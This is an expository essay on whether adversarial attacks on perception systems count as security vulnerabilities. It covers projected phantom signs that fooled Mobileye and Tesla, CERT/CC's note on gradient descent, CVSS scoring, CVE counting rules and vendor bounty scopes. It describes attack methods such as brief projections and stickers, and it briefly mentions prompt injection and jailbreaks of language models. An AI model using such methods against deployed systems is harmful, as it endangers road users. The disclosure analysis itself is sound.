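The main difference is how often the triggering condition occurs, and where. Safety engineers estimate risk by weighting each condition $t$ by its frequency on the road, $P(t)$, and multiplying by the chance $h(t)$ that the car then behaves dangerously. An attacker picks the worst condition from the set $T$ of those they can produce:

$$R_{\text{natural}} = \sum_t P(t)\,h(t), \qquad R_{\text{attack}} = \max_{t \in T} h(t).$$

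A sound safety analysis of natural errors can still miss a serious attack. Suppose a pattern of dirt occurs by chance on one sign in 100 million and makes the car misread the sign nine times in ten. In a billion sign readings, it causes about nine errors, which a carmaker might reasonably accept. If someone paints the pattern on one sign that 2,000 of these cars pass every day, it causes about 1,800 errors a day.

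Unlike snow, an attacker can also adapt. If the carmaker trains its model to ignore one pattern, the attacker can compute a new one. *PHANTOM* (2025) illustrates the problem using pictures that look like solid objects from the right angle. The pictures misled several different detectors, and training on examples could not cover every possible geometry.

These are good reasons to consider intent when estimating the risk, but weaker reasons to let it decide who handles the report. A driver whose car has braked for a billboard can't know whether someone tampered with it. A projection leaves no physical evidence, as Nassi and colleagues point out, so an investigator may not find out either. Sorting reports by intent would also split the evidence. The security team would see laboratory demonstrations without accidents, and the safety team would see isolated accidents with no apparent common cause,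 even if both sets of reports concerned the same fault in the same model. It would be better if either team could accept a report and both teams saw it.

### The phantom experiments

The best-documented dispute over these categories began when a group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel tested phantoms on two commercial driver-assistance systems. The Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera with a small display, only warns the driver, while the Tesla Model X with Autopilot also steers and brakes.

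In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, Nassi and colleagues drove a Renault Captur at about 25 km/h towards a white screen and varied the sign projected on it. The device accepted signs in every false colour they tried. It rejected all seven false shapes, including a triangle and a star, and ignored signs less than 16 cm across. A sign had to appear for only a tenth of a second to be accepted. The attack worked at all hours but best in the evening and at night. In a separate test, the device accepted signs projected onto the leaves of a tree. The group also flew a projector on a drone and cast a 90 km/h sign onto a building beside a city street. The device displayed 90, although the limit was 30.

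With its cruise control set to 18 mph, the Tesla slowed to 14 mph for a picture of a pedestrian on the road. In another test, it followed projected lane lines towards the oncoming lane. In the billboard test, it stopped for a false sign in an advertisement shown on a 42-inch television on a campus road (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021, *Demo*). The car relied on its camera even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors had detected no solid object.

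Accounts differ on how long the stop sign was visible. The project page gives an eighth of a second for the Tesla, but the demonstration paper gives half a second. *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a Wired article that the group's laboratory, Cyber@BGU, reposted, links the eighth of a second to the Mobileye device and gives 0.42 seconds as the time that reliably fooled the Tesla. Half a second is the safer figure for the billboard test.

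### What Mobileye and Tesla replied

The group wrote to both companies between May and October 2019. According to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, the group sent its messages through the companies' bug bounty programmes, and both companies answered that the attacks did not come from an actual vulnerability.

Threatpost prints Mobileye's reply as the researchers relayed it: "There was no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw, and nothing of interest". According to the reply, the device had seen an image of a street sign, and that was good enough. Almost the same words appear in an earlier Ars Technica article, *Signs from above*, as the reporter's summary of a conference call with Mobileye executives. The quoted sentence is therefore probably the reporter's and not Mobileye's, although it may well describe the company's position accurately.

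The researchers' view also changed in press coverage. Threatpost reports them as saying that phantoms are not security vulnerabilities. On their project page, they say only that phantoms are not bugs, which is a narrower claim because a vulnerability under ISO/SAE 21434 does not require a bug.

Tesla gave the researchers two different answers. In 2019 it declined to comment because they had changed the car's internal configuration to switch on an experimental stop-sign feature. The researchers accepted this objection to the stop-sign demonstration and left that demonstration out of the paper they were then publishing, but they replied that they had not altered the functions that braked for the pedestrian and followed the false lane lines. They later ran the billboard test with newer hardware. Before that test was published in 2020, Tesla answered that Autopilot is only for "a fully attentive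 driver" who is ready to take over at any time.

This second answer treats the driver as part of the safety system. Cyber@BGU's *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a reposted Ars Technica article, largely takes Tesla's side. The driver in the lane test braked and took control, as the instructions require. But the article cites a 2019 survey in which nearly half of drivers thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on. ISO 21448 gives driver inattention as an example of what can make such a system unsafe. A warning in the manual is therefore a poor reason to close a report if the maker can foresee that many drivers will ignore it.

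### Has a system that reads a displayed sign done its job?

Mobileye's position depends on what the device is for. The device succeeded if it is meant to report any picture of a road sign, but it failed if it is meant to tell the driver the speed limit, because 90 was not the limit on that street.

The group's own tests count against the first description. They projected 21 numbers that do not normally appear on real speed limit signs. The device ignored 15 of them, displayed one correctly (a 5), and changed the other five into ordinary limits. For example, it displayed 88 as 80 and 190 as 110. The device therefore does not simply report the picture it receives. It also rejects signs of the wrong shape. Its designers evidently meant it to ignore some signs, so it is odd that it accepts one on the leaves of a tree.

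Still, Mobileye has a point about the drawbacks of being strict. Road authorities show real speed limits on electronic screens, and road workers put temporary signs in unusual places, so a car that dismissed every odd-looking sign would miss some real ones. In the Wired article, Nassi concedes that a car that ignores anything its other sensors cannot confirm "will probably have some accidents".

Nassi and colleagues propose a remedy called GhostBusters, a program that examines the light, surroundings, surface and apparent depth of each sign. They report that it caught 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting a real sign. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, zero errors would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with rejecting about one real sign in 1,700. The group also collected its images of real signs at night, so the result may not hold in daytime. A carmaker could reasonably want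 more evidence before installing such a filter.

Lidar would help with a projected pedestrian, because the image has no depth. Charlie Miller, then in charge of vehicle security at the driverless-car company Cruise, told Wired that billboard attacks would not work on most truly autonomous cars for this reason, though the researchers had not tested any such car. Lidar would help less with fake speed limit signs, because real signs are flat too.

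On the conference call, Mobileye limited "spoofing" to inputs that a person would not be expected to recognise as an attack. This makes some sense for a device that only gives warnings, because a driver who sees a drone projecting a sign can ignore the display, and so an obvious fake does little harm. But a driver may not notice a sign that appears for a tenth of a second, and the altered lottery number was meant to go unnoticed, so both attacks would count as spoofing by Mobileye's own test. The definition also fails once the car brakes or accelerates by itself, because the person who could spot the fake no longer makes the decision. Yet according to Ars Technica, the executives thought the same standard of sign recognition would be enough for semi-autonomous cars, with other inputs such as GPS to catch false signs.

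### When regulators act on a perception failure

Regulators have treated failures of perception as safety matters when no attacker was involved. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas equipped with the Full Self-Driving feature, after reports of four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to examine whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond to it properly. It did not need a coding error to investigate a camera's limits, though opening an investigation does not establish that a defect exists.

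In May 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled 1,212 vehicles because their software could let them drive into chains, gates and similar barriers. This had led to a number of minor collisions but no injuries. Waymo had already installed an improved version by then, so the recall formally recorded an existing software update. It is a less clear-cut example than the Tesla investigation, since a car may hit a chain because it failed to detect the chain or because it planned badly around it.

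These cases support a finder who wants to report an induced error as a safety matter. If a carmaker is responsible for a camera that fails in fog, it cannot dismiss a sticker attack merely because the code runs as written. But the cases do not establish that an induced error is a defect. In both, the evidence was a record of actual collisions. The phantom researchers knew of no attack outside their experiments, so a regulator that judges risk by past crashes would have had none to consider.

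However, a demonstration can be enough to prompt a recall. In July 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after Miller and a colleague took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet, although no criminal was known to have done the same. That attack exploited software flaws and could reach cars anywhere in the country, whereas a sticker affects only the cars that pass it. The recall shows that a safety defect may depend on an attacker, but it doesn't settle how much risk a local attack must create to count as one.

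### Whether every misreading deserves the word

If every perceptual error were a vulnerability, the word would lose most of its usefulness. Read literally, the ISO/SAE definition could even include correct behaviour. Someone can deliberately make a driverless car stop by stepping in front of it, and the result is undesirable, but nobody wants the carmaker to remove that behaviour. Researchers already use the word loosely. *Ghost Attack*, for example, calls phantoms a vulnerability, although Threatpost reports that the researchers who discovered them did not.

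Refusing to use the word "vulnerability" at all has a worse consequence, because there may then be no one responsible for handling a deliberate attack. The security team can reply that the system worked as designed, and the safety engineers that their standard excludes cybersecurity threats. The regulator has no crashes to investigate. Each answer is defensible, but together they leave the person who found a repeatable attack with no one to take the report.

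Comparison with a careful human driver would keep the term "vulnerability" from being applied too broadly. An error would count as a vulnerability if an attacker can produce it reliably, it changes what the product does, and a careful driver with the same view would not make it. A person stepping into the road fails this test, because a careful driver would stop too. Snow that a vandal packs onto a sign also fails, because it hides the sign from everybody. A pattern computed to fool the system passes if it works on the actual car. Projections would have to be judged case by case, since some could confuse people as well. The test is less useful for sensors with no human counterpart, such as lidar.

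Someone must be responsible even for an error that fails the test, since a sign hidden by vandals is still dangerous. A carmaker can decline to call the error a vulnerability and pass the report to its safety engineers. ISO 21448 would make this easier if its exclusion explicitly covered only the attack, not the limit in perception that the attack exploits. ISO lists the standard as due for revision.

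## What exactly is vulnerable, and who can fix it

A finder who wants to report the stickered stop sign has to decide whom to tell. The carmaker is the obvious choice, but it may have bought the sign reader from a supplier, who trained the model by a method that nobody owns. The sign belongs to a road authority. CERT/CC's *Terms and Definitions* defines the vendor as whoever created or maintains the vulnerable product, and the *deployer* as whoever has to install a patch or take some other remedy. The vendor writes the patch for a buffer overflow and the deployer installs it, but several other people could also help with a perceptual error.

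### Five places to put the flaw

| Where the flaw lies | Who could act | What a fix would be |
|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | Researchers, and everyone who trains models | A training method whose models resist attack (none is known) |
| Trained model | Whoever trained it | Retraining, for example on altered signs |
| Sensor | The camera maker, or the company that chose the camera | A different or additional sensor |
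| Finished product | The carmaker | Checks against a map or other sensors, or a more limited function |
| Environment | The road authority, or the owner of a billboard or building | Cleaning signs, securing screens, controlling what people bring in |

Changing the environment works best on private premises. A warehouse can require uniforms so nobody wears a pattern that hides them from its cameras. A road authority can clean one sign, but the rest remain vulnerable.

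An attack can exploit one part of a system and be fixed in another. The attack on Windows Hello exploited the near-infrared camera, but Microsoft issued the patch.

The maker of the finished product usually has the widest choice of remedies. A carmaker, for example, can replace the model, add a sensor or make the car rely less on a single reading. The maker also knows who its suppliers are, which an outsider often cannot find out. A finder should normally write to the maker and ask it to pass the report to the model's supplier. The exception is a model that anyone can download, because its publisher may be the only one able to warn all its users.

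### CERT/CC's note on gradient descent

CERT/CC placed the flaw in the training algorithm. Its vulnerability note VU#425163, published on 19 March 2020, concerns models trained by *gradient descent*, the usual way of training neural networks. A model $f$ contains adjustable numbers $\theta$. Training looks for the values that make the average error, measured by a loss $L$, as small as possible over examples $x$ with correct labels $y$:

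$$\theta_\star = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, L\big(f(\theta, x), y\big).$$

Finding the exact minimum of the loss is often impractical, so gradient descent changes the model's parameters in small steps that tend to reduce the loss, and training stops when the result is good enough. Because the loss is an average over the training examples, a model can have a very low loss and still fail on a picture that would almost never occur by chance.

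According to CERT/CC, an attacker who can interact with such a model can "always" make it give a wrong answer and, with enough effort, can choose which one. In the cases CERT/CC knew of, this took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. More access to the model, or knowledge of its training data, makes the attack easier.

The formal version of the claim is less careful. It states that there is a successful altered input $x'$ that differs from $x$ by less than "some arbitrary" amount $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ could be as small as you like, this would be false, because a neural network that clearly prefers "stop" still prefers it after a small enough change. CERT/CC presumably means a change too small for people to notice, but that excludes the stickers on the stop sign, and the note explicitly covers attacks with physical objects.

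CERT/CC's note gives three examples of what an attacker can do: make a speech recogniser transcribe a recording as any chosen text, pass for someone else by wearing printed spectacle frames, and interfere with Tesla's Autopilot. In March 2019, researchers on a closed course made the car change lanes by putting stickers on the road surface, and in January 2020 others did something similar with projections. The projections fit the note poorly, because Nassi and colleagues attribute such phantoms to the training examples rather than to gradient descent.

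The note advises developers to train their models on adversarial examples, test them against known attacks, and practise *defence in depth*, which means surrounding the model with other protections so that one wrong output does not determine what happens. CERT/CC warns against relying on filters that clean up the input before the model receives it, because these fail once the attacker knows about them. Spring and colleagues still list such filters among a deployer's options, so a vendor that offers one as its fix should test it against an attacker who knows how it works.

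CERT/CC notified no vendors because the note described no specific instance of the problem. It also couldn't compile a list of affected vendors, since companies seldom disclose which algorithms they use. The Tesla demonstration, however, was a specific instance, so CERT/CC would have known which vendor to notify and which product to name in a note about that car.

### How an algorithm scores 10.0

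Later in 2020, Spring and colleagues, three of whom had helped write the note, published a thought experiment in which gradient descent receives a CVE identifier. Someone would then have to rate its severity, which under CVSS version 3.1 means answering eight questions while assuming the "reasonable worst case". The middle column below gives the team's answers, and the right-hand column gives defensible answers for a single stop sign altered with stickers.

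| Question | Gradient descent | One stickered stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Where must the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | Physically present (the nearest fit) |
| How complex is the attack? | Low, since software can automate it | High, since the pattern must suit the model and survive changing views |
| Does it need an account? | No | No |
| Must a user do something? | No | No |
| Does the damage spread beyond the vulnerable part? | Yes, from the algorithm to the car | No, the car is the vulnerable product |
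| Loss of confidentiality | None | None |
| Loss of integrity | High | High |
| Loss of availability | High, since the car may crash | None, since the car keeps driving |
| **Score** | **10.0** | **4.2** |

CVSS assigns a fixed number to each answer. For the algorithm, the first four answers give the ease of exploitation:

$$E = 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 3.89.$$

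The three kinds of loss combine into $b = 1 - (1-0)(1-0.56)(1-0.56) \approx 0.806$. Because the damage spreads, the impact is

$$I = 7.52\,(b - 0.029) - 3.25\,(b - 0.02)^{15} \approx 5.76.$$

The score is $1.08 \times (E + I) \approx 10.4$, which CVSS caps at 10.0, its maximum.

Spring and colleagues thought this score was probably unreasonable, or at least out of line with the scores of other vulnerabilities. The worst case is hard to limit for an algorithm with so many uses. Their answers describe different products. An attacker may be able to reach an online image classifier over a network, but only a car can crash, so the 10.0 may not apply to any single product.

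The team suspected that CVSS was the problem, since it already had a poor reputation for rating vulnerabilities in robots and medical devices. They preferred Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which helps each organisation decide how urgently to act instead of giving everyone the same number. A more recent pilot document from the CVE Program recommends adding an SSVC analysis to records where practical.

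The score of 4.2 for the stop sign isn't reliable either. It assumes a "physical" attack, which in CVSS means the attacker touches the vulnerable device, but this attacker touches only the sign. Answering "network" instead would raise the score to 5.9. None of the eight questions is about whether anybody could be hurt. CVSS 4.0, published in 2023, lets an assessor record a danger to people, but this doesn't change the base score. A low CVSS score is therefore not a good reason for a carmaker to set a report aside.

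### The rules and the analysts disagree

Spring and colleagues also checked the note against the rules then in force, version 3.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules*. These recommended recognising an issue as a vulnerability if it violated a product's security policy, and allowed this if a reported issue had a negative impact. The researchers found that both provisions arguably applied and concluded that the note seemed to deserve an identifier.

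Several of the authors and CERT/CC's analysts still preferred to treat the problem as a weakness and list it in a catalogue such as CWE. Their reasons were that nobody owns gradient descent, and that a product using it is not necessarily exposed, because some trained models never receive input from an attacker. Many organisations also require staff to fix every vulnerability with a CVE identifier within a set time, which they could not do here. The paper leaves open whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

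The analysts had the better case, because an identifier helps people find out which products need attention, and this one would have applied to nearly every neural network in use. But a weakness entry, such as CWE-1039, does not identify any particular vendor's product as vulnerable.

The CVE Program's rules have since become more accommodating in some respects and stricter in another. Version 3.0 described a vulnerability, in general terms, as a weakness in "computational logic (e.g., code)", though numbering authorities could use another definition. *CNA Rules v4.0*, from 2024, refers to weaknesses in a product. It also recommends assigning identifiers whether or not a fix exists, which weakens the objection that nobody can repair the algorithm. But it introduced the rule against treating physical attacks as vulnerabilities, an obstacle that Spring and colleagues did not have to consider.

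### Why MD5 could have an identifier

The CVE list does contain an algorithm, MD5, which the current rules cite as an example. MD5 is a fingerprinting method that is supposed to make it extremely unlikely that two different files have the same fingerprint. CERT/CC's *MD5 vulnerable to collision attacks* (2008) reports that researchers described a weakness in 1996 and produced matching fingerprints in practice in 2004, and that a team in 2008 forged a certificate that let them pose as one of the authorities that vouch for websites.

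In this note, as in the one on gradient descent, CERT/CC knew of no practical solution, left the CVSS fields unfilled and listed no CVE identifier. But this note's main advice was "Do not use the MD5 algorithm", and it named Microsoft, Mozilla and Verisign. MITRE published an identifier five days later. The official record, *CVE-2004-2761*, gives both vendor and product as "n/a". A new record like that would probably break the current rules, which require at least one identifiable product.

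People could follow the advice because they had something to switch to. *CVE-2004-2761 Detail*, an entry in the American vulnerability database NVD, reports that one brand of certificate had moved to another algorithm, SHA-1, by 31 December 2008, the day after the forgery became public. SHA-1 later proved breakable too. Gradient descent has no comparable replacement. Even adversarial training, the defence CERT/CC recommends, normally uses it.

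MD5 also had a published specification, maintained by an internet standards body that could act as a kind of vendor. It came with a definite promise that producing matching fingerprints would be impractical, so one practical method is enough to break it. A classifier that misreads one sign hasn't broken any promise made for it, since everyone expects some errors.

Severity scores for MD5 support the suspicion that CVSS is unsuited to algorithms of any kind. INCIBE's *CVE-2004-2761* (2009), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists a score of 5.0 under an older version of CVSS. In May 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA added a score of 9.8 under version 3.1, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2004-2761 (GCVE-0-2004-2761)* (2009). Part of the gap comes from the change of version, but CISA also rated the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, which can only describe the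 worst use someone might make of MD5.

### A trained model and a T-shirt

In their other thought experiment, Spring and colleagues assigned a CVE identifier to a trained model. They used the example of the patterned T-shirt, which fools the object detectors Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, and named the imaginary entry "CVE-tee".

A trained model is easier to treat as a product than an algorithm is, because it has a version and a publisher and may stay in use for years. Even so, the team had trouble identifying the affected models. The T-shirt's creators had not released their code or specified the exact models. Spring and colleagues identified one public copy of each detector that they judged vulnerable, but Faster R-CNN alone exists in versions for at least five programming environments. Nobody keeps a list of the products built on these models.

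A narrower entry can offer more useful advice. A note on gradient descent can only include general precautions, whereas CVE-tee could include specific ones, such as uniforms or infrared cameras, since a pattern of heat is harder to make than a printed shirt. These would make an attack harder but not impossible, because hot objects can mislead infrared cameras too.

The paper predicts at most several hundred such identifiers a year, compared with about 20,000 that the CVE Program issued in 2019. Its greater concern is that researchers would see an identifier as a black mark and stop sharing their models. It considers every trained model vulnerable, so each new one would have an open identifier from the day of its release. Assessors would probably still rate most entries above 9.0, because the worst case for a public model is again whatever somebody might build with it.

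Later opinion has moved towards placing the vulnerability in the finished product. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* rejects identifiers for models outright. The CVE Program's working group on AI has drafted a playbook for vendors and, according to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, holds that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models. The playbook concentrates on prompt injection (hidden instructions to a language model) and malicious model files, not on cameras.

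For perception systems, it is better to assign the identifier to the product than to the model, because the same adversarial T-shirt is harmless to a visitor counter but serious for an alarm. The model can still be repaired. Apple's Face ID identifier was assigned to a product, and Apple said it fixed the issue by improving its models.

### One pattern, five vendors

Suppose a finder has a printed pattern that makes sign readers from five vendors misread a stop sign. The number of identifiers depends on whether the five problems are *independently fixable*. Under version 3.0, a vulnerability was independently fixable if someone could fix it without fixing any other reported vulnerability, and the test was whether a separate code fix was possible. The idea goes back at least to the CVE Program's draft *CVE Counting* (2016), which proposed it to replace counting by type of vulnerability.

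*The CVE program's new rules*, from Semgrep, a company that sells code-checking tools, calls the term's definition too vague to be useful. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which assigns CVE numbers for a family of open-source software, interprets the definition to mean that a change in the product itself must be able to solve the problem. Under that interpretation, retraining the model counts as a fix, but cleaning the sign does not.

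Two of the CVE Program's current rules determine how many identifiers to assign. Under Rule 4.2.13, products that are vulnerable because they share code get a single identifier. Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality or specification. If that functionality or specification can be used securely, each vulnerable implementation gets its own identifier; otherwise, they all share one. Spring and colleagues give floating-point arithmetic, the way computers handle fractions, as an example of something that can be used securely. It has well-known errors, but programmers know how to work around them, so a program that fails to do so has its own vulnerability.

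| What the five sign readers share | Identifiers | Who could fix the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model from one supplier | One, if a model's learned numbers count as code | The supplier |
| Only the training method, which has a secure use | Five | Each vendor |
| Only the training method, which has no secure use | One | Nobody at present |
| Only the training method, and the authority is unsure whether a secure use exists | Five | Each vendor, if anyone |

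Applying 4.2.14 to a training method stretches it, because gradient descent is not really a product. Deciding what "secure" means is harder. If the vulnerability is that *this* pattern fools the model, the answer is five, because each vendor can probably train its model to resist the pattern. The answer is one if the vulnerability is that *some* pattern fools the model, since no vendor knows how to remove that weakness.

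Five is the more useful answer. A driver could look up whether the maker of their own car had responded, and one vendor's fix would not have to wait for a solution to the general problem. But the attacker can compute a new pattern after each retraining. Rule 4.2.8 allows an authority to treat what an incomplete fix leaves behind as a new vulnerability, or to keep using the old identifier. Keeping the old one seems better here, since a new identifier for every pattern would fill the list with near-duplicates.

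These details may change. Participants at a conference on AI in July 2026 identified gaps in how records name products and assign identifiers, but the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) report no clear consensus on broader reform.

### When the vendor refuses

The number of vulnerabilities also determines whom the finder must ask for an identifier. Under the *right of first refusal*, the numbering authority whose scope best fits the product, often the vendor itself, must get the first chance to assign it. The finder may therefore have to approach five vendors if there are five separate vulnerabilities. If the vulnerability is in a shared model, a carmaker that is a numbering authority must notify the model's supplier and, if the supplier is also an authority, let it decide first. This isn't possible if the shared element is gradient descent, because it has no supplier.

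A finder's options after a refusal depend on the reason for it and on whether the attack is public. If a vendor denies that an unpublished problem is a vulnerability, as Mobileye and Tesla reportedly did with phantoms, the finder has to try to settle the matter directly before using the dispute procedure. If a vendor accepts that there is a vulnerability but declines to give it an identifier, the finder has been able since August 2026 to go straight to a numbering authority of last resort, which handles cases that others do not take. Under version 4.0, this kind of refusal also led to a dispute. A finder who is a numbering authority with suitable scope can assign the identifier directly.

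Under another 2026 change, a numbering authority must let people request an identifier without accepting terms that would prevent the authority from assigning it or publishing a record. A vendor that accepts reports only under such terms loses its right of first refusal, and the finder may go to another authority.

If an attack is already public and the vendor declines to assign an identifier or lets its 72 hours pass, the supervising body decides whether there is a vulnerability. If it finds one, it must have another authority assign the identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. No such deadline applies to a refusal before publication, which gives an impatient finder a reason to publish without notice.

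A finder who wins the argument gets a CVE identifier, but the CVE rules do not oblige the vendor to change its product. A vendor that still objects can dispute the record. If the programme accepts that the disagreement is genuine, the record can stay public with a "disputed" tag and an explanation.

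## Scope: what programmes accept, pay for and permit

A finder doesn't need a CVE identifier to report the stickered stop sign attack. Many vendors run a disclosure or bounty programme with its own list of accepted findings, and a vendor can include physical attacks on that list even if it doesn't classify them as vulnerabilities.

A programme's scope can determine whether anyone at the vendor reads a report, whether the vendor pays for it, and whether the finder has a safe harbour. A vendor can refuse one of these and grant another, even when a report is "out of scope". In 2019, Keen Lab, a security team at the Chinese company Tencent, used road stickers to make a Tesla change lanes in a test. Tesla's spokesperson praised the team's report, but it did not qualify for an award, according to FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*.

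Payment matters less for public safety than whether a programme accepts reports and permits the research. A report that nobody reads can't lead to a fix, and a finder who fears a lawsuit may never do the research.

### What 264 AI vendors publish

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how AI companies' disclosure policies treat flaws in AI. They combined lists of AI products in nine categories from the market research firm Gartner into one list of 264 companies. For each company, they looked for a policy in the standard security-contact file, on bounty platforms, through search engines and on the company's website.

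The researchers found 168 policy documents and sorted the text into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. They read the documents by hand and identified 48 companies that mentioned AI vulnerabilities, then used a keyword search to extract the relevant text from those companies' policies. They coded the resulting 422 passages by theme. Two of them independently coded 100 of the passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The team also used archived versions to trace 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025.

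Piao and colleagues found no disclosure channel for 96 of the 264 companies (36%). Another 40% ran a bounty programme, 16% accepted reports without paying, and most of the rest gave only a contact address. Forty-eight companies (18%) mentioned AI risks. The researchers then sorted all the companies into three profiles.

| Profile | Companies | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | Say which AI reports they want, or direct finders to another channel |
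| Silent | 115 (44%) | Take security reports but do not mention AI |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | Refuse AI reports (7 companies) or have no channel for any report (96) |

The "restrictive" label makes the industry look more hostile than it is, since only seven companies in that group actually turn AI reports away. Silence is not refusal either. The code-editor company Cursor has patched flaws involving prompt injection although its policy does not mention AI. (The counts don't quite fit together: 46 proactive companies and seven that refuse make 53, not 48.)

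The study has limited coverage of perception products. Its nine categories are mostly generative AI, chatbots and data tools, with none for cars, face locks or cameras. Google, Apple and Samsung are in the sample because of their other AI products. Only five companies mention adversarial examples in their policies, and four of them accept them. The study reports this as 80% in scope, but the figure would move by 20 points if one company changed its policy.

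When a vendor's policy named the security goal that a flaw would break, such as keeping one customer's data from another, the flaw was in scope 91% of the time, compared with 27% for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model past its maker's restrictions. A finder who can unlock a phone with a printed mask should therefore write "a stranger can unlock the phone" rather than "the model is open to adversarial examples". The wording alone may not get a report accepted, because flaws that break a security goal also tend to be more serious.

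### Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

Of the three large AI companies, Google has the clause that comes closest to covering perceptual errors. Google (2023) first published criteria for AI bug reports on 26 October 2023. Under the heading "Adversarial Perturbation", Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* (undated) accept cases where an attacker can "reliably trigger a misclassification in a security control" and profit from it. They exclude misclassifications that offer no feasible way to harm Google or its users.

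A camera that unlocks a door is a security control, so the clause covers a mask that fools it. A road-sign reader is not a security control, but misreading a sign could plainly harm users, so the stop sign attack does not fit neatly under either entry. A general entry covers anything else that clearly qualifies as a security or abuse issue, and Google's reviewers decide what qualifies.

These rules predate October 2025, when Google moved AI issues into a separate programme. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Google defines an AI issue there as one in which a large language model or other generative system is integral. A sign classifier is not a generative system, so its errors fall outside that definition. A finder with a perceptual error to report may want to ask Google which programme applies rather than assume that the older clause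 still does.

Microsoft's AI bounty terms, revised on 26 November 2024, cover only its Copilot assistant and do not mention cameras or spoofed sensors. They exclude flaws that require physical access to hardware, prompt injections that affect only the attacker, and flaws that Microsoft addresses by changing the documentation rather than the product. Under the same rule, a carmaker could add a warning to the manual and not have to pay the person who reported the flaw.

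Microsoft's servicing criteria for Windows (undated) are a better model. For each security feature, Microsoft states a goal, whether it intends to fix violations and whether it pays for reports of them. The goal for BitLocker, which encrypts disks, is that nobody can obtain the encrypted data while the device is off. A carmaker could settle what its sign reader's security policy is by publishing a similar goal.

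OpenAI runs two bounty programmes. Its security bounty (undated) excludes what its models write in response to prompts, unless the problem has a directly verifiable effect on the security of a service. OpenAI asks finders to report the excluded problems through a separate form. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a safety bounty for some risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. For example, it pays for attacks in which text planted by a third party hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks remain out of scope except in occasional private campaigns. The announcement does not mention physical attacks or sensors.

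### Cars, driver-assistance devices, face locks and cameras

Tesla pays up to $100,000 for flaws in its vehicles, but its *NEW REWARDS section on the brief* (undated) rules out payment for "Confusing Autopilot by modifying the environment, such as adding lines to the road". This is the clearest exclusion of physical attacks by any carmaker discussed here. Tesla tags it "CWE-XKCD-1958", a mock weakness number that refers to an xkcd web comic. In it, one character worries that somebody could paint false lines to make driverless cars crash, and another replies that this would work on human drivers too. That reply is fair for lines that would mislead anyone, but not for patterns that only the model misreads, which Tesla's wording also excludes.

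Waymo's position depends on what the finder attacks. Google shares a bounty programme with its sister companies and lists Waymo's website and apps as in scope, but Waymo (undated) says that research on the cars and their driving technology "is not in scope". Waymo also warns riders that tampering with a car or trying to get round its security controls may lead to legal action, but it does not address someone holding a sign on the pavement.

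Mobileye (undated) invites reports of vulnerabilities in any of its products and promises to review them all. It publishes no list of accepted findings and no safe harbour, and does not mention adversarial inputs. It also "does not allow public disclosure of any identified vulnerabilities", and sets no time limit on this ban. Google, by contrast, asks for reasonable notice and describes its policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". If Mobileye maintains that a phantom such as a projected sign reveals no vulnerability, its ban does not cover the finding and the finder may publish.

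A vendor can refuse to pay for an attack that plainly defeats a security feature, such as a mask that fools a face lock. In its reward rules for Android devices (undated), Google pays for getting past the lock screen through software, but not for spoofing with "fake masks, fingerprints, etc." However, Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* makes resistance to spoofing part of the requirements for Android devices. Google can reasonably prefer a standard test to paying for one mask at a time, although the test may miss a new kind of mask.

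The Belgian computer-vision company Robovision (undated) excludes from scope "physical optical tricks" that change a model's results "without exploiting the underlying software stack", as well as ordinary misclassifications that give nobody access to data or systems. It closes such reports automatically. However, it considers good-faith research under its policy authorised, and it does not list optical attacks among the activities it forbids.

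The table shows how each of these vendors would probably treat a report of a physical attack, and includes OpenAI's treatment of model issues for comparison.

| Programme | Read? | Paid? | Safe harbour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, cars | Yes, judging by 2019 | No | Doubtful |
| Waymo, cars | Not stated | No | Not stated |
| Mobileye, all products | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Robovision, vision software | No | No | Apparently |
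| OpenAI, model issues | Yes, through a separate form | Rarely | Yes |

### Reasons for excluding jailbreaks, applied to a road sign

Tesla and Robovision give no reasons for their exclusions, but Google and OpenAI have explained why they leave out jailbreaks. Brown and Jaycox (2024) give three reasons on Google's behalf in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*.

A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes it hard to assess who is harmed. But when an attacker alters a road sign, the people in and around the car bear the consequences. The attack is closer to prompt injection, where the victim can also be someone other than the attacker. Google and OpenAI both accept some prompt injections, so they already pay for errors that an outsider induces in a model whose code runs as written.

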